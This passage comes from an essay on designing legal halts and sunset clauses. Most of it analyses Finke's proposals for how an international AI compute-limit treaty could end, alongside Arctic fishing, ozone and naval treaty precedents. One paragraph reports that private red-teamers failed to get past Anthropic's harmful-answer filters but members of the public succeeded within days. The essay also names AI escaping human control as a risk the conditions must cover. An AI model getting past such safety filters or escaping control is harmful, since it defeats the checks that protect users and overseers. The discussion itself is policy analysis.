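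David Balton, who chaired the negotiations, notes in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working* (2026) that the halt remains in place and that all ten parties, including Russia, have met every year since 2022. He is hardly a neutral judge, but few other Arctic bodies have kept working normally with Russia since it invaded Ukraine. The halt has also been easy to keep. The parties wrote into the treaty that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable there soon, so *C* is close to zero, and several of them had learned from the Donut Hole how large *L* can be. The halt will become harder to keep if fish move north and the ice keeps retreating before 2037.

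### Expiry after a finding

A halt can also have an expiry date that takes effect only if a named body has made a required finding by then. For product X, the clause might read: "This Act ceases to have effect on 31 December 2034 if the agency has by then found product X safe. If it has not, the Act continues for two years, and the agency must decide again and publish its reasons."

California's halt on nuclear plants partly follows this design, since it depends on a finding by the state's energy commission, but the commission has no deadline for reconsidering.

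With the same invented numbers, whether the design helps depends on *p*. Suppose Parliament never intervenes, and the agency makes the finding 80 per cent of the time when the product has been shown safe and wrongly makes it 5 per cent of the time when the product has not. The expected loss is then (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × *L* + *p* × 0.2 × *C*. At *p* = 0.2 this is 4.4, compared with 24 for plain expiry and 1.2 for a halt that simply continues. At *p* = 0.9 it is 2.3, lower than either alternative.

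The comparison at *p* = 0.2 is slightly biased towards the continuing halt, because its score of 1.2 depends on Parliament never wrongly lifting it. If the agency's rate of wrong findings fell to 1 per cent, the two designs would tie.

The design depends on an agency that is willing to say yes. At *p* = 0.9, the agency has to make the finding in at least 72 per cent of the cases where it is justified for the design to beat plain expiry, and in at least 46 per cent to beat the continuing default. An official who expects blame for an accident and no credit for a useful product could easily fall short of both thresholds. The design therefore requires the agency to decide again in public every two years. This duty cannot remove the official's fear of blame, but it does produce a written explanation that developers and patients can challenge.

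### Loosening a limit in steps

Drafters can also avoid the all-or-nothing choice by releasing a technology gradually. As calculated earlier, 1,000 trials without a disaster give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000. If the agency then allows 10,000 uses, the worst plausible outcome is about 30 disasters. If none occur, the agency can conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, so the worst plausible outcome of allowing 100,000 uses is again about 30 disasters. By increasing use tenfold each time, the agency keeps the worst plausible harm roughly constant while the evidence improves.

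Proceeding in steps works for harms that affect users one at a time, such as a drug's side effects, but not when one failure could be a catastrophe, such as the escape of a virus. People who want to halt advanced AI mostly fear the second kind of harm. Steps would still help with AI if each one revealed problems before they became severe, but researchers cannot promise that.

Lennart Finke discusses a stepped halt on AI through an international limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a system. Finke uses "relaxation condition" to mean a condition that raises the limit when somebody meets it, and imagines a series of gradual increases, the last large enough to amount to repeal.

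The size of the steps is harder to control than it seems, because even a fixed cap loosens as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the slowest estimate Barnett cites, governments that raised the cap tenfold after two years would in effect allow a ninetyfold increase. To cancel out the improvement, they would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. The whaling commission's catch procedure is a precedent for a default of this kind, since its limits shrink when nobody surveys the whales.

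### Finke's criteria and grades

Finke's paper is the most detailed study so far of how an AI treaty should end. It reviews nine arms-control and environmental treaties, including New START's predecessor and the Montreal Protocol on ozone. These treaties deal mainly with members that want to leave early. None ends once its members reach a stated goal, so writing that condition into an AI treaty would be new.

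Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy**: whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies work to satisfy its wording and opponents of AI work to keep it unmet.
- **Verifiability**: whether everyone can tell that somebody has met the condition.
- **Preservation of sovereignty**: whether a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
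- **Precedent**: whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully.

Finke ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from it. Governments that feared AI less would presumably care more about being able to get out of a halt.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
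|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for ending | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

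Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. Finke uses the term for both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. Governments could appoint a council of experts to judge this progress, but they would have to decide what to ask. If they asked for the overall chance of human extinction, a government that worried more about unemployment, or was more cautious than the council, might reject the answer. If they asked about particular technical problems, the council could answer more firmly, but solving those problems might not make AI safe.

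Finke gives an example of how hard even a narrow test is. In 2025 Anthropic had people spend about 3,000 hours trying to get past filters that block harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days, so a council that had certified the filters after the private test would have been wrong.

The medium grade for the accuracy of "no AI-related incidents" looks too high. Finke concedes that a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and that someone who wanted the halt to last could cause an incident on purpose. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, most of them caused by malicious people. Governments could not expect the number to reach zero while existing systems remained in use, so they would have to choose an acceptable number and argue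 about which incidents to count.

A single global AI project would let governments end the race between companies and set one pace for everyone. But if the halt could end only once a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the halt in force by staying out.

### What happens if the parties cannot agree

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. In that time the members, assumed to be the NATO countries and China, would set up an organisation to propose the conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not settle on conditions after five years, they could agree to a two-year extension or else end the agreement. Any member could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

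The four-month notice period is based on an estimate of how fast an outside country could catch up. The quickest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a non-member started building one. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. It also gives the remaining members little warning if the country leaving already has the chips.

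The two-stage plan follows the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research first and agreed on binding limits two years later in Montreal. If the talks on AI conditions failed, however, the limit on computing power would end, whereas failure in Montreal would have removed no existing protection because the Vienna Convention imposed no binding limits.

Members would also have to agree to extend the agreement. If 33 governments each had a 99 per cent chance of consenting to the two extra years, and their decisions were independent, all of them would consent about 72 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, the figure drops to 18 per cent. Even a successful extension would only postpone the problem, since Finke does not propose another. Finke suggests that approval of the conditions by a smaller group of members could be enough. That would help a lot, but the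 United States and China would surely both be in that group, and either could still refuse.

The default affects the talks long before the fifth year. A government that wanted weak conditions, or none, could reject every proposal and wait, because the limit would expire anyway. Governments that wanted strict conditions would have to make concessions to keep any limit at all. Finke argues that requiring the members' agreement prevents conditions that are too lax or too strict. That holds only if a failure to agree hurts both sides about equally, and here it would hurt the cautious side much more. The result would be expiry on a fixed date, which gets a low grade in Finke's table on the criterion that Finke ranks first.

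Reversing the default, so that the limit stayed in force until members agreed on conditions, would fix this. But the cautious governments could then refuse every proposal, and countries hoping for large gains from AI might not sign. An agreement with no end date could also collapse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, notes that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had unlimited duration and that the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

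Finke's appendix contains a warning for designs like the Arctic one. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of battle fleets, the limits would continue after the first term until any member gave two years' notice, which would end the treaty for all five members. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, but each member's power to end the treaty for everyone was stronger than a right to withdraw.

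A compromise would be to give both sides something to lose if talks fail. If members had not agreed on conditions after five years, the limit could rise by a modest fixed percentage each year, say 25 per cent, until they did. Governments in a hurry would get much less than they wanted, and cautious ones would see the limit weaken a little faster than better training methods were already weakening it. If those methods improved threefold each year, the limit would loosen by a factor of 3.75 a year instead of three. Ending the agreement for everyone could require two or more members, while a single dissatisfied member could leave after giving notice. Nobody has negotiated an AI treaty on such terms, and the right percentage would be a guess.
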